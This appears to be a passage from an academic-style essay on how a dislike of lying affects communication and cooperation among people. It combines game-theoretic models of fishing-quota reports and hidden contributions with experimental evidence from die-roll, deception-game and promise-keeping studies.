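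Nearly every skipper lies, but the regulator isn't deceived. A skipper who reported the truth would do worse, because the regulator would still subtract 0.25 from her report. Exaggerating lowers each skipper's payoff by *k* × (*b*/*k*)², or *b*²/*k*. This loss is 0.0625 when *k* is 1 and 0.625 when *k* is 0.1. Skippers who mind lying less can suffer more from it, because they have to tell much bigger lies.

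Some listeners may take reports at face value. Kartik and colleagues show that their presence has much the same effect as a dislike of lying, because it gives the speaker a reason to limit his exaggeration. If a share *a* of listeners is credulous and the speaker cares about the average response, he exaggerates by *b*/*a*. Sophisticated listeners work out the truth, but credulous ones are misled by the full *b*/*a*, so each of them is misled more when there are fewer of them.

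*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) shows that when abundance cannot exceed 1, as in the earlier example, the regulator can't learn everything, whatever the lying cost. Skippers have to exaggerate to distinguish themselves from those with poorer grounds, and those near the top run out of higher figures to report. In the equilibria that Kartik considers most plausible, skippers below some cut-off reveal their abundance through inflated reports, and everyone above it reports the maximum. The table applies his equations to a bias of 0.25, at which reports convey nothing if lying is costless.

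| Strength of lying cost, *k* | Abundance below which reports reveal the truth | Regulator's average loss | Skipper's average loss, including lying costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None | 0.083 | 0.146 |
| 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.032 | 0.139 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.003 | 0.108 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.077 |

When *k* is 1, a skipper whose ground has an abundance of 0.5 reports about 0.74, and the regulator sets his quota at 0.5. Every skipper whose ground has an abundance above 0.66 reports 1 and gets a quota of 0.83. The skipper gains from his dislike of lying here, because the benefit of being believed outweighs his discomfort at lying.

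The regulator could also let the skipper choose his own quota, but she would then lose *b*², or 0.0625. This is about twice what she loses by asking him when *k* is 0.25. Kartik's numerical analysis suggests that when *k* is at least 0.25, asking is better than delegating for any bias.

A skipper who dislikes lying might prefer to say nothing. Kartik considers this option for speakers who always want to seem as high on the scale as possible. The same equilibria still exist, as long as the listener treats silence as coming from a speaker at the bottom of the scale.

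### When a slight preference for honesty is enough

In the quota example, the skipper's dislike of lying has to be fairly strong to help much, because he weighs it against a bigger quota. A much weaker dislike can be enough if the rules leave him nothing to gain by lying. A weak dislike can also help with a problem that the third view left open. Rules that make honesty an equilibrium may have other equilibria in which people lie, such as the one where all the plumber's clients write positive reviews. Economists who study full implementation look for rules under which every equilibrium leads to the right decision.

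Dutta and Sen (2011), in *Nash Implementation with Partially Honest Individuals*, assume that at least one person is partially honest, meaning that she tells the truth unless lying would get her an even slightly better outcome. They also assume that there are at least three people, all of whom know the true state of affairs, and that the planner who has to decide doesn't know it. The planner need not know who is partially honest.

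Under these assumptions, the planner can achieve any goal that satisfies a condition called no veto power, which requires the planner to accept any option that everyone, or everyone but one person, likes best. Eric Maskin had shown that with selfish people, the goal must also satisfy a demanding condition called monotonicity. Monotonicity means that if an option is right in one state and wrong in another, somebody must rank it lower against some alternative in the second state than in the first. If one person is partially honest, the goal no longer has to satisfy monotonicity.

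In Dutta and Sen's rules, everyone announces a state, a decision and a whole number. If everyone, or everyone but one person, announces the same state and a decision that is right for it, the planner makes that decision. Otherwise, whoever named the highest number chooses. When everyone agrees on such an announcement, nobody can change the decision alone, so nobody has a reason to deviate from the truth. If they all tell the same lie, the partially honest person prefers to tell the truth because doing so doesn't change the decision, so the shared lie is not an equilibrium. If the announcements conflict, nearly everyone could get her favourite option by naming a higher number. This can be an equilibrium only if the outcome is already the favourite of all those people, in which case the no-veto-power condition makes it acceptable.

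*Role of honesty in full implementation* (Matsushima, 2008) also finds that even a weak preference for honesty eliminates unwanted equilibria. Dutta and Sen describe the result as applying to people who have incomplete information and who all lose a little utility when they lie. The planner can impose small fines, but the rules also rely on choosing outcomes by lottery.

In *Simple Mechanisms and Preferences for Honesty*, Holden, Kartik and Tercieux (2012) criticise earlier rules for relying on lotteries or on contests to name the highest number. They propose a simpler arrangement for two people. Suppose two skippers both know that a fishing ground is poor. A small quota is worth 5 to each skipper and a large one is worth 15, whatever the state of the ground. The first skipper's report sets the quota for both. The second skipper's report is used only as a check, and the first skipper pays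 a fine of 12 if the two reports differ. Suppose also that the second skipper values telling the truth at 0.01. Each cell gives the first skipper's payoff, then the second's.

| | Second reports "poor" | Second reports "rich" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First reports "poor" | 5, 5.01 | −7, 5 |
| First reports "rich" | 3, 15.01 | 15, 15 |

The second skipper can't affect his own quota, so he does best to tell the truth whatever the first one reports. The first skipper can foresee this and tells the truth too, which gives him 5 instead of 3. If the second skipper had no preference for honesty, both could report "rich" and get 15, and neither would have a reason to change his report.

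But a preference this weak is easy to overcome. The first skipper would gain 10 if both lied, so he could offer the second a bribe hundreds of times larger than the value the second puts on honesty. People may also care about telling the truth in only some of what they must report. Holden and colleagues mention someone who feels obliged to report her own preferences truthfully but not other people's. *Treading a fine line* (Lombardi and Yoshihara, 2017) examines how far Dutta and Sen's theorem still holds under weaker notions of truth-telling.

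The main limitation is that most of these rules rely on what other people know. Holden and colleagues extend theirs to some cases of incomplete information, but only if nobody has information that the others lack. A person with only a slight preference for honesty will lie for material gain when she alone knows how burdensome her work is or what she contributed.

### When honesty can support cooperation

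When contributions stay hidden, agents therefore need a stronger dislike of lying. The following simple model, which doesn't come from the literature, is a way to work out how many honest agents cooperation needs.

Two agents form a partnership. In each round, each can pay *c* to give the other a larger benefit *b*. Neither sees what he has received until the partnership ends, but after every round each reports whether he paid. The partnership lasts for another round with probability *δ*, which serves as the discount factor.

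A share *h* of agents is honest and suffers at least *c* from each lie they tell. The others don't mind lying. They never pay, because nobody would notice if they did, and they always claim to have paid, because this keeps an honest partner paying. Honest agents pay until either partner admits to not having paid, and then stop for good.

An honest agent hears "I paid" from honest partners and liars alike, so he goes on thinking that his partner is honest with probability *h*. If he keeps paying, he expects to gain *hb* − *c* in each round, or in total

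(*hb* − *c*)(1 + *δ* + *δ*² + …) = (*hb* − *c*) / (1 − *δ*).

If he doesn't pay and admits it, he expects *hb* in the current round, since an honest partner will still have paid, and nothing afterwards. Paying is at least as good if

(*hb* − *c*) / (1 − *δ*) ≥ *hb*, which simplifies to *δ* ≥ *c*/(*hb*).

He could also keep his money and claim to have paid. But he would save only *c* and would suffer at least that much from the lie.

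| Share of honest agents, with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1 | Lowest discount factor at which honest agents keep paying |
| --- | --- |
| All | 1/3 |
| Three quarters | 4/9 |
| Half | 2/3 |
| One third or less | None |

When a third of agents are honest, a payment of 1 brings an expected return of 1. An honest agent therefore loses nothing by ending the cooperation, and he has no incentive to keep paying, however patient he is.

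If everyone is honest, the threshold discount factor is *c*/*b*, the same as for selfish partners who can see each other's payments. Complete honesty is therefore a perfect substitute for monitoring in this model, but cooperation still depends on the threat of punishment. If honest agents kept paying a partner who admitted he hadn't paid, each would do best never to pay and to admit it every time, so cooperation would fail without anyone lying. By contrast, a strongly guilt-averse agent might pay without any threat if he thought his partner expected it.

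The response to an admission doesn't have to be permanent. If partners stop paying for *n* rounds and then start again, honest agents keep paying as long as

(*hb* − *c*)(*δ* + *δ*² + … + *δ*ⁿ) ≥ *c*.

With *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and *δ* = 0.9, an interruption of one round is enough if everybody is honest, but three rounds are needed if half are. Shorter interruptions would waste less when payments sometimes fail by accident and an honest agent reports the failure.

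In this model, only honest agents ever admit that they haven't paid, so the punishment never falls on liars. Even so, an admission can't earn a partner extra trust as proof of his honesty, because a liar loses nothing by making a truthful admission. If admissions earned extra trust, liars would make one too, and then go back to claiming that they had paid. Silence has to count as an admission, since otherwise an honest agent could keep his money and avoid the subject.

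### Whether honest agents would last

A liar earns *c* more per round than an honest agent in these partnerships. Both receive *b* when their partner is honest, but only the honest agent gives up *c*. With *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and half of agents honest, liars earn an average of 1.5 per round and honest agents earn 0.5.

If agents copy those who earn more, or if successful agents have more offspring, the share of honest agents will fall. With a discount factor of 0.9, honest agents keep paying until their share drops below 0.37. They then stop paying and say so, which leaves liars with nobody to exploit. Cooperation therefore breaks down while more than a third of agents are still honest. Everyone then earns nothing, so selection no longer favours either type.

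In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function, Would He Want One with a Conscience?* (1987), the economist Robert Frank argued that honest people can persist if others can recognise them by involuntary signs such as blushing. This holds even if recognising them takes some effort, as long as it does not take too much.

The partnership model can show how this works. Suppose that an honest agent can make sure of an honest partner by spending an average of *s* per round on examining candidates. He then earns *b* − *c* − *s* instead of *hb* − *c*, so examining them is worthwhile when

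*h* < 1 − *s*/*b*.

With *b* = 3 and *s* = 0.6, the dividing line is an honest share of 80 per cent. Below it, honest agents examine candidates and pair up with each other. Liars are left with other liars and earn nothing, so the honest share grows. Above it, honest agents do better without checking. Liars then find honest partners and earn more than honest agents do, so the honest share falls. The population therefore moves towards a mixture of mostly honest agents and some liars. If *s* were above *b* − *c*, or 2 in this example, an honest agent would lose more by examining candidates than he could gain from cooperating.

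Frank's argument depends on signs of honesty that liars can't easily copy. Once blushing or an open face earns trust, a liar who can imitate it has much to gain, so Frank's solution needs something like the costly signals of the second view. His solution also makes part of an agent's hidden type visible, although the agent's contributions can stay hidden.

*Evolution of Preferences* (2007), by Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya, shows how much depends on this visibility. In the model, agents meet at random and act on their preferences, but their material payoffs determine which preferences spread. If agents can't observe each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game with material payoffs. In the partnership game with invisible payments, that means nobody pays. If agents can observe preferences perfectly, a stable outcome must be efficient. Even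 a small chance of observing them can destabilize some inefficient outcomes.

Preferences that nobody can observe may still survive if agents don't meet at random. Suppose that a share *r* of partnerships always pairs agents of the same type, perhaps because people learn honesty from their neighbours and also work with them, while the rest form at random. An honest agent then meets an honest partner with probability *r* + (1 − *r*)*h*, and a liar does so with probability (1 − *r*)*h*. As long as honest agents keep paying, they earn

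*rb* − *c*

more per round than liars do. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, honesty spreads if more than a third of partnerships pair like with like. Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull reached a more general result in 2013 in *Homo Moralis*. When preferences are unobservable but like tends to meet like, selection favours people who give some weight to what would happen if others acted as they do, and that weight grows with the tendency of like to meet like.

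## How strong people's aversion to lying is

In the partnership model with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, cooperation requires more than a third of agents to be honest. It is hard to find out whether that many people are honest, because nobody, including the researcher, can detect the lies being studied.

### A die that only one person sees

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2013), in *Lies in disguise*, measured lying with a task in which honest answers follow a known pattern, so lies show up in a group's answers even though nobody can tell who lied. At the end of other experiments in Zurich, students rolled a die in private and were asked to report the first number they rolled. Reporting a number from 1 to 5 earned them that many Swiss francs, and reporting a 6 earned nothing. The experimenters stayed out of the room and invited the students to roll again to check that the die was fair, so the number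 left showing did not reveal the first roll.

A student who claims to have rolled a 5 may well have done so. But if all 389 first-time participants in the basic version had told the truth, about one in six would have reported each payoff. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi found a different pattern:

| Payoff reported, in francs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of participants | 6.4% | 7.2% | 11.6% | 12.6% | 27.2% | 35.0% |
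| Share if everyone were honest | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |

Nobody gains by falsely reporting a payoff of 0, so the 6.4 per cent who reported it were presumably honest people who had rolled a 6. For each of them, there should be five equally honest people who rolled another number, which puts the honest share at 6 × 6.4, or about 39 per cent. The share reporting 5 francs was 18.3 percentage points above the one sixth expected if everyone were honest. One in six of those who would always claim 5 francs rolled a 5, so only five sixths of them add to this excess, and their share of all participants is 18.3 × 6/5, or about 22 per cent. Both figures are upper limits.

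The remaining participants are harder to classify. More people reported 4 francs than chance would predict, so some must have lied without claiming the maximum. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi suspect that these participants were trying to make the lie less obvious.

Modesty explains little of this restraint, since 29 of 34 students took all 5 francs when they could simply choose a payment between 0 and 5, without a die. Reports did not change significantly when the payoffs were tripled, when the money came from another participant, or when the experimenter could not learn who had reported what. But among 111 people who took part twice, the share reporting 4 or 5 francs rose from 52 per cent the first time to 77 per cent the second. By the same arithmetic as before, at most 27 per cent were honest the second time and up to 42 per cent claimed the maximum whatever they rolled.

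### How much money people leave behind

*Preferences for Truth‐Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined data from 90 studies in economics, psychology and sociology, covering 44,390 people in 47 countries. In all of the studies, people reported the result of a private draw that used dice, coins or chips from an urn. Several other studies have found that people who report high numbers in such tasks also tend to cheat more outside the laboratory.

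To compare the studies, Abeler and colleagues put every report on a scale where −1 is the lowest possible payoff, 0 is the average payoff of an honest group, and +1 is the highest possible payoff. A group of selfish people would average 1, but the actual average was 0.234.

Suppose a task pays between nothing and a dollar, and honest people earn 50 cents on average. Someone who always lies to get the maximum earns a dollar, which is 50 cents more. The average participant gains 0.234 × 50, or about 12 cents, of this extra money and so earns 62 cents, forgoing about three quarters of the possible gain. If the task were a coin toss for a dollar, 62 people in 100 would claim to have won. If no winner claimed to have lost, 12 of the 50 losers would have lied.

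The three-quarters figure may be slightly too high, because the average counts every decision equally. This gives more weight to experiments in which each person reported many times, and people lied less in those experiments. When Abeler and colleagues counted each person equally, the score rose to 0.321, meaning that people gave up about two thirds of the possible gain. The Zurich students in the table gave up about 59 per cent.

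The amount at stake made surprisingly little difference. The maximum gain from misreporting ranged from a few cents to 50 dollars, yet an extra dollar changed the score by only −0.005 in comparisons across studies and +0.003 in comparisons within them. If people's dislike of lying were worth a fixed amount to them, higher stakes should have led to more lying. Someone whose dislike was worth 2 dollars would tell the truth when a lie gained 1 dollar, but not when it gained 50. The dislike seems to grow with the gain from lying, at least over this range. This would help cooperation, because the honest partner's dislike of lying has to be worth at least *c*, however large *c* is. But the average participant could gain less than 5 dollars, and these experiments can't show what people would do for a year's income.

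Repetition didn't reduce honesty much either. In experiments that asked people to report many times, the score rose by only about 0.001 per round. When people repeatedly reported one of two equally likely outcomes, only 3.6 per cent claimed the better one every time. The students who returned to the Zurich experiment changed far more, perhaps because they had time between sessions to think about what they could have earned.

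Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, in *The Truth About Lies*, reviewed 565 experiments, including games in which one person misleads another and tasks in which people report how many number puzzles they solved. Across this wider range of tasks, they found that the size of the reward does affect dishonesty. They also found more dishonesty in laboratories than in the field, and substantial evidence of publication bias in almost every measure.

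About as many people lied about puzzles as about dice, but those who lied about dice exaggerated considerably more. One explanation Gerlach and colleagues consider is that a perfect puzzle score sounds less believable than a lucky roll.

### Wanting to be honest and wanting to look honest

If people worry about how believable their reports sound, a dislike of lying can't be their only motive. They might also copy what they think others do, dislike earning more than others, or feel guilty about letting somebody down. Abeler and colleagues turned many such explanations into formal models and found eleven that could account for the results of the 90 studies. A wish to look honest could not explain the results on its own, because people with only that motive would often all give the same report, which never happened.

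They then ran four tests, with 1,610 students in Nottingham and Oxford, to narrow down the eleven.

In the first experiment, students drew a chip from an envelope of 50 and reported whether it was worth £4 or £10. In one version, 5 of the chips were worth £10, and in the other, 30 were. Abeler and colleagues chose the group sizes so that about 131 people in each version would draw £4. When £10 chips were rare, 80 people reported £4, but when they were common, only 43 did. If nobody who drew £10 reported £4, the share of people with £4 chips who lied rose from 39 to 67 per cent.

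Claiming £10 after drawing £4 is the same lie in both versions and gains the same £6, so someone who dislikes only the lie itself should behave the same way in both. But the claim is more believable when most of the chips are worth £10. The result is worrying for groups that depend on reports of contributions that they cannot check. As more members contribute, a claim to have contributed becomes less suspicious, so free-riders may find it easier to make.

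The second test changed what students believed about other people. Abeler and colleagues asked one group to imagine an experiment in which few participants had reported £10, and another group to imagine one in which many had. Both groups then guessed what share of earlier participants had really reported £10. The guesses averaged 41 per cent in the first group and 62 per cent in the second. Yet 55 per cent of the first group and 49 per cent of the second reported £10 themselves, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test was too small to detect effects below about 15 percentage points, but a simple model in which people mind lying less when others lie predicted a rise of 21 points.

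For the remaining two tests, students drew a number from 1 to 10, either from an envelope or on a computer that recorded it. Those who used the computer then took the number of pounds they reported from an envelope on their desk and left without meeting the experimenter. The experimenter could later see that somebody at a particular desk had lied, but not who. Reports were considerably lower when the computer recorded the draw. Nobody in that version reported less than they had drawn, which people might do if they mainly wanted to avoid earning more than others.

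| Motive | Fits more lying when high draws are common | Fits no effect of beliefs about others | Fits less lying when the draw is visible | Fits no reports below a visible draw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dislike of lying only | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dislike of lying that weakens when others lie | No | No | No | Yes |
| Dislike of unequal earnings | No | No | No | No |
| Guilt aversion | No | No | No | No |
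| Dislike of lying and a wish to be seen as honest | Yes | Can fit | Yes | Yes |

(Guilt may still matter between partners. The only person these students could let down was an experimenter.)

Only two closely related models passed all four tests. In both, people dislike lying and also care what others conclude from their report. In one model they care how likely others think it is that they lied, and in the other they care how much others think they dislike lying.

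Abeler and colleagues put numbers to the first of these for a die that pays 1 to 6. A person who reports *r* gets

*r* − 3 (if the report is a lie) − *θ* × *L*(*r*).

Here *L*(*r*) is the share of liars among people who report *r*, and *θ* measures how much a person cares about looking honest. Values of *θ* are uniformly distributed across people from 0 to 12. In equilibrium, 37 per cent of those who report a 6 are lying, as are 15 per cent of those who report a 5 and none of those who report a lower number.

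Take somebody who has rolled a 1. The truth is worth 1 to her, claiming a 6 is worth 3 − 0.37*θ*, and claiming a 5 is worth 2 − 0.15*θ*. She does best to claim a 6 if *θ* is below about 4.5, to claim a 5 if it is between 4.5 and 6.7, and to tell the truth if it is higher. So 38 per cent of people who roll a 1 claim a 6, 18 per cent claim a 5 and 44 per cent are honest. People who roll a 2 lie only if *θ* is below 2.7. People who roll a 3 or more never lie, since they can't gain more than the 3 that a lie costs them. Putting this together gives the following reports:

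| Number reported | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of people, according to the model | 7% | 13% | 17% | 17% | 20% | 27% |

This is close to the average pattern in the 90 studies. It includes people who lie without claiming the maximum, giving up 1 point for a less suspicious report. In the simple model, if the roll were visible, any lie would be obvious whatever number was claimed, and only 17 per cent of people who rolled a 1 would lie, all of them claiming a 6. The model does not fully match the experiment with recorded draws, where about 40 per cent of the liars still claimed less than the maximum.

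Uri Gneezy, Agne Kajackaite and Joel Sobel reached much the same explanation in 2018. According to Abeler and colleagues, they also varied the odds of the draw and whether researchers could see it, and got similar results. In their model, how much people mind a lie depends on what they gain from it, and some people mind lying more than others, but all care equally about how honest they look.

It is less clear whose opinion people care about. The students in Zurich did not lie more when they could drop their unused coins into a box in a sealed envelope, so that nobody could connect a student with a report. The experimenters in Nottingham couldn't identify liars either, yet recording the draw reduced lying. Perhaps people dislike the thought of somebody discovering a lie, even if that person will never know who told it. Or perhaps people find a number on a screen harder to misremember in their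 own favour.

### Lies told to another person

In most of these tasks, the money people gain by lying comes from the experimenter. Abeler and colleagues found that people claimed somewhat less when it came from another participant. The score for how much they claimed fell by 0.045 in comparisons across studies and by 0.095 in comparisons within studies.

The victim of a lie is more prominent in Uri Gneezy's 2005 deception game. The sender knows what each of two options would pay both players. The receiver chooses between the options knowing only the sender's message about which would earn her more. According to *Measuring lying aversion* (Gneezy, Rockenbach and Serra-Garcia, 2012), 17 per cent of senders lied when a successful lie gained them 1 and cost the receiver 10, and 52 per cent lied when it gained them 10 at the same cost to the receiver. Senders also lied less when the receiver had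 more to lose.

These senders responded to the size of the gain far more than people who report dice rolls do. They may have weighed their gain against another person's loss, and a gain of 1 does little to justify making someone else lose 10.

Matthias Sutter pointed out in 2009 that a sender in this game can try to deceive the receiver by telling the truth, if he expects her to do the opposite of what he says. Some senders told the truth for this reason, so counting false messages understates how many people tried to deceive.

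Gneezy and colleagues designed a game that removes this motive. The sender sees a number from 1 to 6, reports a number *r*, and earns 10 + 2*r* whatever the receiver does. The receiver earns 10 if she follows a true report, 0 if she follows a false one, and 3 if she ignores the report. In Munich, 36 senders played 24 rounds with changing partners.

When the true number was 1, a sender could gain 10 by claiming a 6. Senders did so in 52 per cent of their reports and told the truth in 36 per cent. When the true number was 5, they could gain only 2, and they claimed a 6 in 33 per cent of reports and told the truth in 60 per cent. Many senders gave up a guaranteed gain to avoid lying, but few did so consistently. Only five of the 36 told the truth about every number in all 24 rounds, and another five exaggerated whenever they could. In the last six rounds, 19 per cent of senders were always truthful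 and 22 per cent always exaggerated. The senders knew that the experimenters could see their lies, so they might have lied more in private.

Receivers followed more than 80 per cent of reports of 1 to 5, but only 46 per cent of reports of 6. This was reasonable, since following a 6 earned them about as much as ignoring it. But it meant that receivers were more likely to ignore a truthful report of 6 than to follow it.

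### Honesty or limited reasoning

Truthful messages can also come from people who have no objection to lying but don't think very far ahead. Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang raised this possibility in their 2006 paper *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, after having people play a version of the game between the biased skipper and the regulator. Senders revealed less as their interests moved away from the receivers', as Crawford and Sobel predicted. But senders still revealed more, and receivers trusted them more, than the theory predicts. Cai and Wang showed that players who reason only a few steps ahead would behave in much this way.

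Suppose a skipper with a bias of 0.25 thinks the regulator takes reports at face value. When the true abundance is *t*, he reports *t* + 0.25. A regulator who reasons one step further subtracts 0.25 and sets the quota at *t*. She learns the exact abundance unless it is above 0.75, when adding 0.25 would take his report past the maximum of 1. In equilibrium, selfish skippers with this bias would tell her nothing about abundance.

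In the model by Kartik and colleagues, skippers whose dislike of lying has strength *k* = 1 also add 0.25, and the regulator also subtracts it. The two explanations can predict the same reports, so it is hard to tell them apart with a game like this.

The die-roll task gives clearer evidence of an aversion to lying, because there is no listener to outguess and a higher report pays more. Senders in the Munich game can work out their own earnings just as easily. Limited strategic reasoning can't explain why people in these two settings gave up money to tell the truth, so at least part of the reluctance to lie must be genuine.

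Some people may still fail to notice that they could lie. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi asked 41 newcomers to guess what others had reported, and 29 per cent expected every payoff to be equally common, compared with none of the 19 people who had already taken part. In three studies that Abeler and colleagues analysed, encouraging people to roll again raised the average score by about 0.17. The extra rolls may have given people the idea of reporting a better number, or an excuse for doing so.

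In games where players have to think about how others will respond, people probably tell the truth partly because they prefer honesty and partly because they don't think through what lying could gain them. In Cox and Stoddard's public goods game, for instance, players became less truthful when they had to plan their messages in advance. Figures from such games therefore overstate how many people would stay honest once they understood the gains from lying.

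### Differences between people, and lying together

Lying varies less between countries than one might expect. In countries where Abeler and colleagues had a decent amount of data, average scores mostly lay between 0.1 and 0.5. Women scored 0.057 lower than men on average. Students scored about 0.1 higher than other people, so experiments with students may exaggerate how much the general public lies.

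People within the same group differ much more, since some never lie and others always do when it pays. This matters for the partnership model, in which an honest agent who meets a liar gains nothing from the average level of honesty. The example requires a third of agents to be honest. The upper limit for the newcomers in Zurich, 39 per cent, is barely above that, and the 27 per cent for those who came back and the 14 per cent of senders in Munich who never lied are below it. These comparisons are rough, because many of the people who lied did so only when the gain was large. But they suggest that unconditional honesty is too rare to support cooperation unless the benefit is several times the cost or honest people can find each other.

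People are also less honest when they and a partner profit from the same lie. In *The Collaborative Roots of Corruption* (2015), Ori Weisel and Shaul Shalvi had one player roll a die in private and report the number. A second player saw the report, rolled in private and reported too. If the two reports matched, both players earned that number in euros, and otherwise they earned nothing. Honest pairs would match in one round out of six on average, but the pairs reported a match in about four rounds out of five. People who did both rolls alone also reported more matches than chance would produce, but the pairs reported them roughly one and a half times as often.

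When group members' contributions are hidden, a member who lies usually harms the others. A fishing crew that shares the proceeds of a false logbook is more like Weisel and Shalvi's pairs, because its members gain together from the lie. Loyalty within the crew may therefore make its reports to the regulator less honest.

### Deceiving without lying

People who dislike lying can often get what they want through other forms of deception. Alempaki, Burdea and Read (2021), in *Deceptive Communication*, studied this in three experiments with 3,615 participants. A sender wanted a receiver to choose red, but the receiver would earn more by choosing the true colour. When that colour was blue, the sender could tell the truth or use one form of deception. Depending on the group, this was a direct lie, a claim not to know, a partial truth, or silence. Each sender had only one way to deceive, so Alempaki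 and colleagues could compare how acceptable each one was.

Senders deceived significantly more often when they could use a partial truth or stay silent than when they had to lie outright, even though they expected a direct lie to work at least as well. Direct lies did persuade receivers more often than any of the evasions. When senders in another experiment knew that the receiver would later find out what they had done, the gap between lying and evading shrank. Partial truths were still significantly more popular than lies, but silence was not. Evasions therefore appeal to people partly because they are hard to prove, but people also seem to mind making a false statement more than a misleading one.

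Vague answers can let people lie less often and still earn more. Sun and Papadokonstantaki (2023), in *Lying Aversion and Vague Communication*, had people privately see a number from 1 to 10 and report it for money. In one task they had to name a single number, and in another they could name several and were paid according to one of these, picked at random. When the reports were anonymous, people lied less often if they could be vague, but the numbers they reported were higher on average. Most of those who gave vague answers named the true number and 10.

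Someone who has seen a 2 and reports "2 or 10" earns 6 on average instead of 2, and the report still includes the true number. If everyone added a 10 to their true number in this way, average earnings would rise from 5.5 to 7.75, half the increase they could get by always claiming 10. People who never lied would then take a larger share of the possible gain than the average participant in the 90 studies, who took about a quarter.

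When the experimenter could see who had sent which report, people gave vague answers even more often, but far fewer chose the obvious pairing with 10. They probably realised it looked like a lie.

A group that relies on its members' dislike of lying therefore has to treat both silence and vague answers as admissions. But some people who would have been vague will then lie instead, as the leaders in the experiment by Serra-Garcia and colleagues did when they had to state the return precisely.

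## Whether honesty holds up cooperation in experiments with hidden contributions

People in a joint project report on their own conduct rather than on a chance outcome such as a die roll. If they speak early enough, they can still make their statements true by doing what they said. Honesty is therefore most likely to support cooperation in experiments on promises.

### Promises in a partnership

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, studied promises that the listener can't directly check. A principal can refuse to work with an agent, in which case each gets $5. If she accepts, the agent decides whether to make an effort. If he shirks, he gets $14 and she gets nothing. If he makes the effort, he gets $10, and she gets $12 with probability 5/6 and nothing otherwise. She isn't told what he chose, so if she gets nothing, she can't tell whether he shirked or she was unlucky.

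A selfish agent shirks, so a principal who expects this refuses, and both get 5 dollars when they could have had 10 each on average. In some sessions in Santa Barbara, the agent could first write to the principal in his own words. In others, the principal wrote to the agent, and in the rest nobody wrote. Charness and Dufwenberg also ran a harder version in which each player got 7 dollars if the principal refused.

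| Payoff from refusing, and who could write | Principals who accepted | Agents who chose effort | Pairs in which both did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 dollars, nobody | 56% | 44% | 20% |
| 5 dollars, agent | 74% | 67% | 50% |
| 5 dollars, principal | 67% | 39% | 26% |
| 7 dollars, nobody | 23% | 25% | 8% |
| 7 dollars, agent | 47% | 49% | 31% |

A principal who accepts earns, on average, 10 dollars times the share of agents who make an effort. In the first version, this average was 4.40 dollars without messages, less than the 5 she would have earned by refusing, and 6.70 dollars when agents could send them.

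Just over half of the agents who could write promised to make an effort. Of these, 79 per cent did so, compared with 33 per cent of those who made no promise. Part of this gap is probably because agents who already intend to make an effort are more willing to promise it. But that can't explain why the overall rate of effort rose by more than 20 percentage points when agents could write. Messages from principals had no such effect, so the agent's own words seem to matter.

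### Keeping one's word or avoiding guilt

Charness and Dufwenberg think promises work through guilt. An agent who promises effort expects the principal to count on it, so he would feel guilty about letting her down. After the agents had chosen, the researchers asked them to guess how much effort principals expected. In every version, agents who made an effort guessed higher than those who shirked. When agents could write and refusing paid 5 dollars, the two groups' guesses averaged 73 and 45 per cent respectively.

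They also provide evidence against the alternative explanation, a fixed dislike of lying. Many agents made an effort even when nobody could send a message and there was no lie to avoid. Among agents with similar guesses about what principals expected, those who could write a message were no more likely to make an effort than those who could only read one. But the guesses are weak evidence for guilt, because an agent who has decided to make an effort may assume that others expected it.

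In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, Vanberg (2008) tried to separate the two motives by switching some people's partners after they had promised. In Jena, 192 students played eight rounds, with a new partner each time. They first chatted in pairs, and 79 per cent promised to make the effort if the choice fell to them. The computer then gave one player in each pair the agent's choice, with the same payoffs as before but in euros, and the other player could not refuse. In half the pairs, it also replaced the other player with someone from a different pair. The player with the choice knew about the switch and could read the new partner's earlier chat. The new partner didn't know, so her expectations depended only on what her original partner had promised her.

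| Player with the choice had made a promise, and now faced | How strongly he thought she expected effort (0 to 1) | Made the effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The person he had promised | 0.80 | 73% |
| Someone who had received a promise from another player | 0.76 | 54% |
| Someone who had received no promise | 0.62 | 52% |

People were much more likely to make an effort for a partner they had promised than for one who had been promised by someone else. If people kept promises only to avoid disappointing others, the first two rates should have been about the same. Someone else's promise raised what players thought their partner expected, but it left their behaviour almost unchanged. Familiarity doesn't seem to explain the difference either, since players who kept the same partner but had promised nothing made the effort only 52 per cent of the time.

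Later experiments have mostly supported Vanberg on this point, though not conclusively. When researchers told people what their partners actually expected, generosity hardly varied with those expectations. When other researchers withheld some players' messages from their intended recipients, 39 per cent of those players who had written a promise were still trustworthy, compared with 11 per cent of those who had written something else. But people who make promises may be more trustworthy to begin with. A repeat of Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment under stricter anonymity produced much the same results, so people probably don't keep promises in order to look honest to the experimenter.

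The dispute matters for groups in which no one trusts anyone's reports, because in such groups only members who value keeping their word for its own sake would still keep it.

### A promise and a report of the same deed

In *Lying about what you know or about what you do?*, the informed players withheld their money less often when they talked about their own contribution than when they talked about the return. Promises help explain this difference too.

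As in the experiments on leading by example, the return was low, intermediate or high with equal probability, and the intermediate return put the players in a prisoner's dilemma. But here the informed player's partner could not see her contribution. If she disliked lying only slightly, her best choice at the intermediate return was to keep her money and say whatever would persuade him to contribute, whether that was "the return is high" or "I contribute".

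When informed players with an intermediate return talked about their contribution instead of the return, the share who kept their money fell from 86 to 67 per cent. The share telling the truth rose from 20.6 to 41.1 per cent.

One plausible explanation is that a player gives up less by avoiding a lie about her contribution than by avoiding a lie about the return. A player who says "I contribute" can make it true by contributing, and her partner may still contribute too. A player who admits that the return is only intermediate will probably lose her partner's contribution. Another plausible explanation is that "I contribute" sounds like a promise, and people feel more strongly about breaking promises than about other lies.

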